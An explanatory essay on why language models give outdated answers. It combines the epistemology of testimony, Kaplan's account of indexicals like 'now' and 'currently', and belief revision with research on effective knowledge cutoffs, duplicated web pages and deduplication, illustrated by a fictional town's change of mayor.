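# Outdated testimony and knowledge cutoffs in language models

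## Training text as testimony from many dates

Almost everything a large language model can say about towns, laws, prices or people comes from text that people wrote before the model came into use. They wrote it at many different times, and some of it was true then but is false now. People keep asking the model questions for months or years after its developer stops collecting text. The problem of outdated testimony is determining when this old writing supports a claim about the present.

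Suppose Helen Marsh is the elected mayor of a town called Eastmere in 2019, and her name appears all over the web, in council minutes, a notice of a school prize-giving and photographs of a new swimming pool. In 2021 the local newspaper prints one short article containing the sentence "Paul Odell is the mayor of Eastmere." A developer collects a huge amount of web text, including these pages, until 2023 and trains a language model on it. In 2026 a user asks the model who the mayor of Eastmere is.

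Marsh is listed as the officeholder on more pages, but Odell is listed on the latest one. Neither fact establishes who holds the office in 2026. Odell may still be in office, may have resigned in 2022 without any page the developer gathered mentioning it, or may have lost an election in 2025, after the gathering ended. The user sees a name in a fluent sentence and has no way to tell which of these happened.

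### How a language model comes by its facts

A language model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, and that training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that these predictions fit real text better. After "The mayor of Eastmere is", a trained network tends to give a high probability to names that followed similar words in its training text. To write an answer, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

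Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on a corpus that often contains trillions of words from websites, books and articles. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples of prompts with good responses, and then on people's rankings of competing responses. According to experiments reviewed in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), most of the model's facts come from pretraining.

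A model's statements about itself are a partial exception. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, followed two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 stages of pretraining and, for OLMo 2, three of post-training. The stock denial that assistants give when asked about their minds was almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the small set of example dialogues used afterwards. A model's stated knowledge cutoff may have a similar origin, in which case it is weak evidence about what the corpus contains.

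A model's weights stay fixed once training is over. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) concludes that later changes in the world therefore cannot affect the output of the model alone. If Odell loses in 2025, the Eastmere model's weights don't change. A user who corrects the model may get a better answer for the rest of that conversation, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next one unless the application stores it and loads it again.

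Newer information can also enter through the input. A system prompt is text that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's question, usually where the user can't see it. It sets rules and tone, and it can give today's date. In retrieval, software looks up documents when the model is used and adds them to the input with the question. Retrieval is only as useful as the documents it finds. Reynolds lists the stale index among its characteristic failures. This is a stored catalogue of documents that is out of date, so the search returns outdated material. If a search in 2026 finds only the 2021 article, it gives the model more information about 2021 but none about what has changed since.

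Developers commonly publish a knowledge cutoff, the date they give as the end of a model's training data. The reported cutoff for the Eastmere model is 2023. This date does not guarantee that the training data covers every subject evenly up to that point. For a particular source, the effective cutoff, the date of the version that the model's knowledge matches best, can be much earlier.

### Testimony, justification and defeat

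Philosophers use "testimony" more widely than lawyers do. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, testimony occurs whenever one person tells another something, and a belief rests on testimony when the hearer holds it because of what the speaker said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, much of what anyone knows about history, science and politics comes from testimony. Few residents of Eastmere, for example, watched the votes being counted; the rest read the result or heard it from a neighbour.

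A belief is justified if the believer has evidence or grounds that indicate it is true, or formed it in a way that tends to lead to truth. A justified belief can still be false. Someone who read in a careful newspaper in 2021 that Odell was mayor had a justified belief even if the editor had confused two candidates.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a hearer needs before testimony can justify a belief. Reductionists, following David Hume, require positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not rest wholly on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that people have a presumptive right to believe what others tell them. The Stanford entry gives a hard case for each view. For reductionists, it is a traveller in a foreign city who asks a passer-by for directions and is told that the hotel is three blocks down the road. Believing this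 seems perfectly reasonable, though the traveller knows almost nothing about the speaker. For non-reductionists, it is Jennifer Lackey's example of a notebook, apparently in English, dropped by visiting aliens. The finder has no particular reason to doubt what it says, but believing it straight away seems gullible.

Both camps also require that the hearer have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens a belief's justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who adds a spoonful from a bowl labelled "sugar" to their coffee, tastes salt, and can no longer justifiably believe the label. Defeat can also be partial. In a case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a man sees drops on the window and believes that it is raining. His wife then comes in dry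 and tells him that the neighbour is spraying the house with a hose. If she has the look she gets when she is teasing him, her words may weaken his justification without removing it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater, which applies to old reports. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose that in 2026 a woman believes, based on the 2021 article, that Odell is mayor. A news item from last month naming someone else as mayor would rebut her belief. If she learns that Eastmere has held an election since 2021, but not who won, the article is undercut. It is still equally good evidence of who was mayor in 2021, but weaker evidence of who is mayor now.

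Until she hears of the election, she has no such reason to doubt. Events in Eastmere can make her belief false without making her unreasonable, because reasonableness depends on her evidence. A further question is whether merely knowing that five years have passed is a defeater, and how strong a one. For reductionists, the passage of time also raises a question about the newspaper's reliability, since a newspaper can be reliable about the year it appeared without being reliable about a later year.

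### Whether anyone is testifying

A training corpus can be treated as testimony because the model gets nearly all its facts from what people have written. A reporter went to the count in Eastmere or phoned the town hall, but the model received only the sentence the reporter wrote. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) quotes Lackey's definition of testimony, which requires an act of communication by which the speaker reasonably intends to convey some information, or which others reasonably take to convey it. The reporter's article and the council minutes both meet this definition, so much of the corpus was testimony from writers to their readers. It is less clear whether it is also testimony to the model. Whether the model's output is testimony to the user is a separate question with its own literature.

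Nobody in Eastmere wrote for the model. That alone need not matter, since people learn from letters and diaries addressed to somebody else. A more serious difficulty is that people who hear testimony come to believe it, while pretraining rewards the network for predicting a text's words whether the text is a news report, a novel or a lie. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe a range of positions. At one end are those who think it is a category error to ascribe beliefs to models. At the other, Cappelen and Dever argue that because we ordinarily treat models as answering questions, we are justified in crediting them with the beliefs that answering involves. Goldstein and Levinstein are in between. They accept that models have robust internal representations, but doubt whether states whose expression changes with the wording of a prompt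 are stable enough to be beliefs.

Reynolds's position does not depend on settling this. On this view, a text-trained model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a speaker or hearer. Those products have some value where the original writers corrected their claims against the facts and training preserved the effects of those corrections. But propaganda, which its writers adjust to please an audience or a party, can leave equally lasting traces. Reynolds also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a body of text better than the identity and provenance of individual records, and that fluent errors will be most common on obscure or recent matters. These predictions rest on an argument about structure rather than on measurement, but they fit the Eastmere case well. Training could preserve the link between Marsh's name and the office but lose the dates on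 the pages, which a human reader would check first.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take the strictest view of what a user receives from a machine. They argue that its output is not testimony and in itself gives nobody a reason to believe anything. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that to assert something is to undertake a commitment that others may call on the speaker to defend. A machine cannot assert, on this view, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. They compare it to Brandom's parrot, which squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener may infer that something red is nearby because the squawk is a reliable sign of it, but the parrot has not told anyone anything. When people justifiably rely on a machine, Sparrow and Flenady argue, some human being has vouched for it and can be made to answer for it.

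Others find this too strict, or want a new category. Freiman traces the usual refusal to count AI output as testimony to three assumptions, that a testifier must have intentions, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be a possible object of trust. He proposes keeping these requirements for human testimony and using "AI-testimony" for output that has propositional content, is produced without another human's direct involvement, and seems to the hearer similar to human speech. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers an airport announcement that either an employee or a computer might make, in the same words and over the same loudspeaker. The computer's version may be called a "quasi-assertion", but this doesn't mean that travellers learn from it differently, because the attitudes behind an assertion may play no part in how a hearer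 gets knowledge from it.

The strongest form of the objection is that neither training nor answering involves testimony in the full sense, because no believer is told anything when a model is trained, and nobody vouches for the answers it gives.

Even if a language model is more like a parrot than a witness, we can still ask whether old evidence supports its claims about the present. *The Polite Liar* (2025) shows that this doesn't require crediting the model with a mind. If a system with no access to tracking data outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday", the claim is unjustified, whatever is or is not going on inside the system. The same test applies to "The mayor of Eastmere is Paul Odell", produced in 2026 from a 2021 article. A parrot responds to what is in front of it now, but the model's output depends on what was in front of a reporter years earlier. Anyone who relies on that correlation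 or vouches for the model therefore has to ask whether it holds across the interval. Users are in the worst position to ask because, as *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) points out, an answer without citations leaves them with only the model's reliability to go on. They cannot see that the evidence is an article, let alone how old it is.

### Three dates and the errors between them

Every answer of this kind involves the date the text was written, the date the model's training data ends, and the date the model is used. For the latest evidence about Eastmere, these dates are 2021, 2023 and 2026.

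An answer can be out of date before the model is released, because facts can change between the time a text is written and the training cutoff. Even if the corpus includes the article about Odell, the model may answer "Marsh" because many more pages repeat the older claim. The corpus may also lack the newer claim. If Odell resigned in 2022 and nobody wrote about it, or the pages that mentioned it never reached the developer, then "Odell" was already wrong when collection stopped. A recent cutoff does not fix this gap in coverage.

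A model's weights contain no information about events after its training cutoff. If an election took place in 2025, after the cutoff, better handling of the training corpus could not reveal who won, though a retrieved document could. A subtler mistake is to treat a past year as the present. If a model used in 2026 answers as though it were still 2023, it may describe the 2025 election as upcoming, and it will calculate people's ages as three years too low. Including today's date in the system prompt can help with this mistake, but it does not tell the model who won.

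For the evidence itself, the relevant interval is the time from writing to use. "Paul Odell is the mayor of Eastmere" is a tensed claim, so its truth depends on when someone makes it. Copying the sentence from 2021 into 2026 creates a new claim that the reporter never made. "Paul Odell was mayor in 2021" is a dated claim and can be repeated safely. People are also likely to measure the interval from the model's cutoff instead of the date of writing. A user who knows the reported cutoff will think of the answer as three years old, but the article behind "Odell" is five years old and the pages behind "Marsh" are seven.

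## What "now" means in a text written earlier

A claim such as "Paul Odell is the mayor of Eastmere" is tensed if changing the day on which somebody makes it, while keeping its words and the town's history the same, can turn it from true to false. A dated claim names the time it is about, so the day on which somebody makes it doesn't affect whether it is true.

Grammar doesn't always show whether a reader needs to know when a sentence was written. A reader who doesn't know the date of a text can't place "last Tuesday", "two years ago" or "the newly elected mayor" in time, even though these phrases look fairly precise. "On 3 May" has the same problem without a year. But the timeline entry "2021: Odell becomes mayor" is dated, even though its verb is in the present tense. The past tense in "Odell was mayor in 2021" means that nobody could properly have used the sentence in 2019, but once 2021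 is over, it never needs changing.

In *Demonstratives*, the philosopher David Kaplan (1977) gives the example "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077", which expresses the same thing no matter who uses it or when. He remarks that such sentences are useful to people who want to leave historical records. Newspapers are full of tensed sentences because their readers usually know what day it is.

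### The standing rule and the occasion

Kaplan's theory is about indexicals, words such as "I", "here", "now" and "tomorrow", whose reference depends on the context in which someone uses them. A context consists of a speaker, a time, a place and a possible history of the world. The character of an indexical is the rule for its use that every competent speaker knows. The rule for "now" is that it refers to the time of the context. The content is what the rule picks out in a particular context, such as noon on 3 May 2021. If one person says "I was insulted yesterday" today and another says it tomorrow, the two utterances have the same character but different contents, so one may be true and the other false.

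Kaplan represents character and content as functions. Character takes a context and returns a content. Content takes a circumstance, which is a possible state of the world and usually a time, and the content of a whole sentence returns true or false. So without a context, nobody can work out whether a sentence containing "now" is true.

"Paul Odell is the mayor of Eastmere" is in the present tense, though it doesn't contain the word "now". Kaplan discusses a similar sentence, "I am writing", which he wrote at 10 a.m. on 26 March 1977. On the traditional view, the present tense contains a hidden "now", so the sentence expresses that Kaplan is writing at that hour, which is always true if it is ever true. Alternatively, the sentence expresses that Kaplan is writing, without specifying a time, and this stopped being true when he stopped writing. On either view, a fact-checker who wants to know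 whether the Eastmere reporter was right should look up who was mayor in 2021. But on the first view a reader of the article learns a permanent truth about 2021, while on the second the reader learns something that may need checking again next year.

### "I am not here now"

On Kaplan's theory, "I am here now" is true whenever somebody says it, because speakers are always where they are when they speak. "I am not here now" should therefore always be false. Yet a caller who hears it on an answering machine learns something true. Philosophers call this the answering machine paradox. In a footnote, Kaplan accepts that "now" in such a message refers to the time of playback. He also mentions Keith Donnellan's suggestion that if sound travelled very slowly, a language might have one word for the time of speaking and another for the time of hearing. English has only one, so the audience has to work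 out which time is meant. Stevens (2020) calls such messages "displaced communications" and thinks they are common in everyday life.

One reply is the remote utterance view, which Briciu defends in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*. It treats a recording as a tool for speaking at a distance, so the owner of an answering machine speaks when somebody rings. Kaplan's unchanged rule for "now" then gives the right time. Bianchi (2009) presents a problem for this view in *Recording Speech Acts*, adapted from Stefano Predelli. Ridge leaves home at 8 in the morning and expects Brooke back at 5. He leaves her a note saying that he is not here now and asking her to meet him at a café in two hours. Brooke is late and reads it at 10 in the evening. If Ridge speaks when she reads the note, he is asking her to come at midnight instead of 7. It may also be a mistake to settle when the speaker spoke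 before settling which time "now" refers to. *On Detonating the Metasemantics of Indexicals in Answering Machine Cases* reports a clear intuition about which time "now" refers to in a recorded message, but none about when the speaker said it.

Predelli argues that "now" in Ridge's note refers to 5 p.m., when Ridge expected Brooke to read it. The rule for "now" stays the same, and the writer's intention selects the context it applies to. Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, objects that this gives speakers too much freedom. Suppose a lecturer opens the door to students who are waiting for an absent colleague and shouts "I am not here now", intending the colleague to count as the speaker. On Predelli's view the lecturer has said something true, although no student could have understood it. Predelli replies that what people manage to communicate is a poor guide to what their words mean. But as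 Michaelson points out, the same reply would defend Kaplan's original theory against the answering machine example, leaving no reason to adopt Predelli's. Bianchi's version seems to escape the objection, because she counts an intention only if the speaker has made it available to the audience.

Other philosophers change the rule itself. In Jonathan Cohen's version, "I" refers to the person who made the recording, but "here" and "now" refer to the place and time of playback. This works for answering machines but not for postcards, since "It is beautiful here now" on a postcard is not about the hallway where someone reads it. Cohen suggests that "now" on a postcard isn't an indexical and may refer back to the date written or stamped on the card. Michaelson replies with an example in which the writer posts the card several weeks late, after the weather has turned. The postmark gives the wrong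 date, but what the writer wrote is still true.

Michaelson proposes instead that each medium acquires its own convention. In conversation and on postcards, "now" refers to the time of production, and on answering machines it refers to the time of playback. People settle on a convention when they repeatedly need to understand each other and several ways of doing so would work equally well. They have not settled on one for video wills, where a speaker can use "today" for the day of the recording, when they met their lawyer, or for the day the family gathers to watch it.

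Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This*, defends Kaplan's theory as it stands. He argues that "now" on an answering machine refers to the time of recording, if it refers to anything. Callers learn of the owner's absence by imagining the owner speaking at the other end of the line and working out what would make the message true in that pretence. Connolly compares this to a game in which a girl pretends that her bicycle is a horse. When her mother tells her that the horse is getting wet, the girl understands that the bicycle is getting wet, though "horse" does not mean "bicycle". Cohen's rule can't easily handle another of Connolly's cases, in which a voicemail message plays from the phone company's processing centre but callers take "here" to mean the address they rang.

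Michaelson doubts that any explanation of this type can succeed. A speaker can usually cancel what they convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. But if Eliot says "I am not here right now" in his answering machine message and adds that he is at home at the time of the call, he seems to contradict himself. That suggests the time of playback is part of what the words mean.

### "Currently" in a newspaper and in a model's answer

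Suppose the 2021 article reads "Paul Odell is currently the mayor of Eastmere", and someone finds it in a library in 2026. Connolly holds that "now" in letters, emails and podcasts typically refers to the time of production. "Currently" in a newspaper works the same way, so here it refers to 2021. Michaelson's approach gives the same result if newspapers follow the convention for postcards, as they seem to. On Predelli's view, "currently" also refers to 2021, because the reporter was writing for people who would read the paper that week. Someone reading it five years later doesn't change this any more than Brooke does.

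Cohen's rule and the remote utterance view have more trouble. Applied mechanically, they imply that the reporter is making a claim about 2026, yet nobody calls an old newspaper wrong because a mayor has since lost an election. Cohen could say that "currently" refers to the date at the top of the page. A defender of remote utterances could say that a newspaper preserves something the reporter has already said, whereas an answering machine lets its owner say something new to each caller.

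On web pages, it is less clear what time "currently" refers to. A council's website might have a page headed "Your mayor" that its staff promise to keep up to date, so visitors reasonably take "currently" to mean the day of their visit. But the staff don't update the copy that a developer puts in a training corpus. At best, that copy is evidence of who was mayor on the day it was collected, and it isn't even that if the staff had neglected the page. "Currently" can therefore refer to the day of publication in one document and the day of collection in another document in the same corpus, with nothing in the sentence to show which is meant.

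Inside a quotation, "tomorrow" counts from the day the speaker said it. If an article contains the sentence 'On Monday the clerk said, "The count is tomorrow"', the count was due on Tuesday, whatever day the reporter wrote the article. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025) tested how four models from 2024 interpret such words. For "tomorrow", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro always counted from the day of the report, whether or not the word was inside a quotation. GPT-4o did so in 94% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 83%. This is correct only outside quotation marks. Developers have since replaced all four models, but the results show how a system can get ordinary sentences right by defaulting to one reading, without following the rule for quotations.

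Suppose a user asks in 2026 who the mayor is, and the model answers, "Paul Odell is currently the mayor of Eastmere." "Currently" could refer to 2021, when the reporter wrote the article, to 2023, when the training data ends, or to 2026. Theories that disagree about answering machines mostly agree that it refers to 2026, because the model generates the answer seconds before the user reads it. Kaplan's rule and Cohen's both give this result.

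"Now" refers to the time when it is used, even if the speaker doesn't know the date. Kaplan imagines an heiress who has been kidnapped and locked in the boot of a car. She thinks "It is quiet here now" without knowing where she is or what time it is, but her words still refer to that place and time. Similarly, when a model running in 2026 writes "currently", the word refers to 2026, even if the model has no access to the date or its verb tenses suggest that it is treating the year as 2023.

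"Currently" would refer to 2021 only if the answer were something like a recording of the reporter's words. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, but an answer like this one is usually a new sentence based on many documents. Even if it matched the article word for word, the user would see no byline or date connecting it to 2021.

The best case for taking "currently" to mean "in 2023" would come from Predelli's or Michaelson's view. On Predelli's view, if models have no intentions, the relevant intentions are presumably the developer's, and a developer who offers an assistant to the public in 2026 intends its answers for people in 2026. A developer who privately meant every "currently" as "in 2023" would fail Bianchi's test unless users could tell. On Michaelson's view, people could in time adopt a convention that "currently" from a chatbot means "at the cutoff", but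 they would have to expect this regularly and know the cutoff date. A user who asks who the mayor is now isn't following such a convention. An answer that begins "As of 2023" doesn't need one, which is part of the case for dated assertion as a remedy.

Connolly is inclined to think that words nobody asserts have no content. If he is right, and if machines assert nothing, as Sparrow and Flenady argue, then "currently" in the model's answer doesn't refer to any time. His account of pretence would still explain how the user understands the word. The user imagines a well-informed person answering the question at that moment, and that person would mean 2026 by "currently".

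### Keeping a belief after losing count of the days

People face a version of this problem in their own memories. Suppose that yesterday you said "It is a nice day today" and believed it. Kaplan asks what you must believe today to have kept that belief. Gottlob Frege observed that to say the same thing a day later, a speaker must replace "today" with "yesterday". Rip van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and thinks he has slept for one night, will make that replacement, but his "yesterday" will refer to the day before he woke, about which he knows nothing. If keeping the belief depends on making the right replacement, he has lost it. Kaplan finds this strange and leaves the problem open.

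Gareth Evans argued that someone who loses track of time can lose beliefs without noticing, just as someone who loses track of an object can lose their beliefs about it. Perry (1997), in *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters*, disagrees, and holds that it is "remarkably easy" to retain a belief. On Perry's view, as Bozickovic (2005) describes it in *Do Characters Play a Cognitive Role?*, Rip can still think of the day his belief is about as "that day, the day I remember", or, if his memories fade, as "that day, the day I acquired this belief". He doesn't need to know how many days have passed to think of it in either way.

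Bozickovic objects that Rip has no reason to fall back on anything, since he doesn't know that "yesterday" is now the wrong word. In Bozickovic's view, Rip's memory of the day preserves the belief, and words such as "yesterday" only express it. He gives the example of a man who thinks at 11:58 p.m. that today is a nice day. Three minutes later, the man can't tell whether midnight has passed, so he doesn't know whether to say "today" or "yesterday", but he plainly hasn't stopped believing what he believed before. This seems right, and it means Evans asks for too much. To keep the belief, a person needs some continuing link to the day itself, even if they can't place it on a calendar. When Rip learns how long he has slept, he can replace "yesterday" with "that day" because he still remembers which day he meant.

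A learner that stores "Paul Odell is the mayor of Eastmere" without its date is worse off than Rip, because it has no memory of a day in 2021 to refer back to. In Kaplan's terms, it has kept the character and lost the context, so it can't recover the content. "The day I acquired this belief" would at best refer to a moment in training, and developers commonly mix documents from many years together, so the order in which the learner saw them is little evidence of the order in which they were written.

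Telling Rip today's date is enough to show him his mistake. The learner would also need the article's date to work out how old the report is, or whether it is older or newer than "Helen Marsh is the mayor of Eastmere". Names and events that appeared near the sentence may allow a rough guess at the date, but that guess can be wrong.

### Correcting a mistake and keeping up with a change

Computer scientists who study belief change distinguish beliefs that were wrong from the start from beliefs that became wrong when the world changed. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, explains that a program needs belief revision to correct the first kind and belief update to correct the second. In his example, a woman believes that she left her book and glasses together on the patio. If she learns that the book is indoors, she revises her belief and concludes that the glasses are indoors too. If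 she instead sees that the grass is wet, she updates her beliefs and concludes that the book is still on the patio but has got wet.

Real cases often involve both update and revision. Boutilier describes a warehouse program that believes it is snowing on a certain road and expects its trucks to be late. When one arrives on time, the program has to update its belief about where the truck is, but it may also have to revise its belief about the snow, which perhaps never fell.

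Suppose a learner has stored "Helen Marsh is the mayor" and then reads "Paul Odell is the mayor", both without dates. Since Eastmere has only one mayor at a time, the sentences conflict. Under standard revision, the learner accepts the new report, treats the old belief as an error, and concludes that Marsh was not the mayor. Under update, the learner takes the old belief to have been true earlier and the new report to be true now, so it concludes that Odell has replaced Marsh. This is right only because the learner read the reports in the order they were written. If it uses update but reads the 2021 article before the 2019 council minutes, it will wrongly conclude that Marsh has replaced Odell.

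Friedman and Halpern (1999) argue in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that revision can cope with a changing world, as long as the propositions used to describe it don't change their truth value. They therefore think it is misleading to say, as writers on the subject usually do, that revision is for a world that stays the same and update is for one that changes. If somebody moves a block, "The block is on the table" becomes false but "At time 0 the block is on the table" stays true. They note that Bayesian updating, the standard way of adjusting probabilities to new evidence, similarly assumes that truth values stay fixed. Anyone who counts the pages naming Marsh against the pages naming Odell makes a similar assumption, because the count treats them all as evidence about one question with one fixed answer.

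Friedman and Halpern replace each proposition *p* with a set of propositions "*p* is true at time *m*", one for every time *m*. They show that update on the original propositions is very close to revision on the dated ones. The main difference is that standard revision, unlike update, requires all possibilities to be ranked in a single order of plausibility, though some versions of revision drop this requirement.

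Dates also make it possible to correct beliefs about the past. In an example that Friedman and Halpern discuss, a woman parks her car with a full tank, goes indoors, and later comes out to find the car where she left it. She then notices that the tank is no longer full. She might suspect that her husband borrowed the car while she was indoors. Update, as they model it, places surprising changes as late as possible, so it implies that the fuel disappeared after she came out. It works only from her current beliefs about the car and can't revise her beliefs about what happened earlier. A learner that updated this way on the article about Odell would place his arrival just before the article appeared and attribute anything the mayor did in 2020 to Marsh.

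The Eastmere reports are consistent once they are dated. Let M(t) mean that Marsh is mayor at time t, and O(t) that Odell is. The town has one mayor at a time, so M(t) and O(t) can't both be true for the same t. The minutes support M(2019) and the article supports O(2021), and the learner can read them in either order. Together they imply that the office changed hands in between. If another document named Marsh as mayor on the day of the article, at least one of the sources would be mistaken, and the learner would have a reason to revise. Even if every report is accurate, O(2026) doesn't follow from O(2021) without a further premise about how long mayors of Eastmere tend to stay in office.

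## Why a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff

The Eastmere model's reported cutoff of 2023 does not mean that its knowledge of the town dates from 2023, though a user could easily read it that way. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which this mistake would be costly. Someone asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, but the model's knowledge is best for the 2022 tax code.

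Developers also differ in what they mean by the date. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), it may cover only the pretraining data, so the human rankings that developers collect later can give a model a little information about later events. A model's knowledge may extend a few months past its reported cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model: the end of its training data and its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these dates are July 2025 and January 2025. In a 2026 version of the table, both dates are January 2026 for one model, while for another the reliable date is five months before the end of the data.

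Even two dates can't show how the age of a model's knowledge varies by source. Cheng and colleagues introduced the effective cutoff, which is measured separately for each source and is the date of the version of that source the model matches best. The same model may have an effective cutoff of 2022 for the tax code and 2019 for an encyclopedia, even though its developer collected text until 2023.

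### Finding the version a model matches best

Most developers keep their training data private, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a way to estimate effective cutoffs from the model alone. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. Each month's set covers the same topics, so any differences between months come from edits. They also collected 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 to include a source that grows by adding new documents instead of revising old ones.

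They then measured how well each model predicted each month's text. At every point in a page, a model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the log loss, which is zero if the model was certain of the right token and grows as the probability shrinks. Perplexity is a way of reporting the average log loss over a whole text of N tokens:

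perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it) )

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and 1 is the minimum. Suppose a Wikipedia page about Eastmere named Marsh as mayor until 2021 and Odell afterwards. A model that strongly expected Marsh's name would have a slightly lower perplexity on the older versions of the page than on the newer ones.

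Cheng and colleagues used the first 512 tokens of each Wikipedia page and the first 256 of each news article. Occasionally a page became a redirect for a month, which made its perplexity jump, so they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of each month's measurements before averaging the rest. They rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1 and took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. Many curves have a broad, shallow bottom, so they advise reading the result as a range of dates.

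On the news articles, the results matched the developers' stated cutoffs. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity began to rise with articles from early 2020. This was the easier test because an article published in March 2018 has no later edition.

The Wikipedia results varied much more. Three of the model families, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were trained on the Pile, an open collection of 22 datasets. Its makers deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and all three families had a clear drop in perplexity at that date. The RedPajama models had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in their training data, but they matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019 best. FalconRW's developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best predicted Wikipedia text from around January 2020, because it had learned that text from other websites that reproduce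 Wikipedia's pages.

Larger models didn't do better. Cheng and colleagues tested Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion weights and LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion, and within each family the lowest point stayed at the same date.

### Old pages in new crawls

These training corpora are open, so Cheng and colleagues could check the estimates against the text. They indexed nearly four trillion tokens and searched them for documents resembling each Wikipedia page. They matched each document to the closest monthly version of the page, and kept it only if changing at most 20% of it would produce that version. In RedPajama, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023, and perplexity was lowest around the months that most documents matched.

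Most of the older versions came from Common Crawl, a web archive that releases a new collection of pages, called a dump, roughly every month. Each dump contains whatever the archive's software finds online at the time. If a website copied the Wikipedia page about Eastmere in 2019 and never updated it, the 2023 dump can contain the 2019 text. A dump's date is therefore only the latest date at which its pages could have been written. Developers then combine several dumps, and the same outdated page may appear in each. RedPajama used five dumps from 2019 to 2023. The official 2023 copy of Wikipedia added one up-to-date version of each page to a corpus that already held many older ones.

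Developers still build corpora this way, and on a larger scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a corpus that began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl dumps, dated mid-2013 to late 2024. Filters removed 84.9% of the documents for faults such as short length, repetition or consisting largely of stock phrases, but an outdated page can have none of these faults.

The amount of text a corpus has from a given year also depends on the crawler's settings. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied three widely used corpora with dumps going back to 2013. The number of distinct websites doubled in one and tripled in the other two in 2017, when Common Crawl expanded the list of addresses it visited. *RedPajama* (2024), which describes a later and larger RedPajama corpus, reports far fewer documents from the 2014 to 2016 crawls, up to ten times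 fewer in German. A mayor who took office in a year of wide crawling could have more pages in the corpus than a predecessor for that reason alone.

### Near copies and deliberate copies

Developers try to remove repeated text, a step called deduplication. The simplest method deletes a document or passage that exactly matches another. "Fuzzy" methods also delete documents that are very similar. Cheng and colleagues found that many copies survive both. FalconRW contains two versions of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that share a long passage, differing only in that one version's footnote numbers are higher by one. In C4, a corpus made from a single 2019 dump, they found two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differ only in their spacing. The RedPajama web data contains ten exact copies of a passage about Adam Sandler, though its makers had deduplicated that data paragraph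 by paragraph.

Deduplication can also remove copies that developers included on purpose. One set of Pythia models was trained on the ordinary Pile and another on a deduplicated version, which no longer had the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues found that the second set lacked the sharp low point at March 2020 and best matched an earlier date, because older Wikipedia pages in the Pile's web data now made up a larger share. This is their best evidence about causes, because the two sets differ mainly in which copies were removed, while the models in their other comparisons differ in many ways at once.

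The order and scope of deduplication also matter. When Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) prepared 114 monthly dumps for *TiC-LM*, a study of keeping models up to date, they removed near copies only within each month. They note that removing them across months might delete an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed. Deduplication of the later RedPajama corpus ran from the newest dump to the oldest, so it kept the newest copy of any recurring page. The order makes no difference to what a model reads if the copies are identical. If they are near copies, it could determine whether the model reads an outdated fact, such as a former mayor's name, or the updated one.

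### Ten copies of a page

A small example shows how copies turn into answers. Suppose a corpus contains ten copies of a page about Eastmere. Eight date from before the change of mayor and continue "The mayor of Eastmere is" with Marsh's name, and two date from after it and continue with Odell's. Nothing earlier on the page shows which kind it is. A predictor gives Marsh the probability p and Odell the probability 1 − p. Its average log loss over the ten pages is

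−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest where its slope is zero, so 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p) and p = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss there is about 0.50. A predictor that gave the two names equal chances would have a loss of 0.69, and one that favoured Odell by four to one would have 1.33. Training to reduce log loss would therefore push a model away from the correct current answer and toward Marsh. Every user who asks will get the answer "Marsh" if the program always picks the most probable name, and four in five will if it picks names in proportion to their probabilities.

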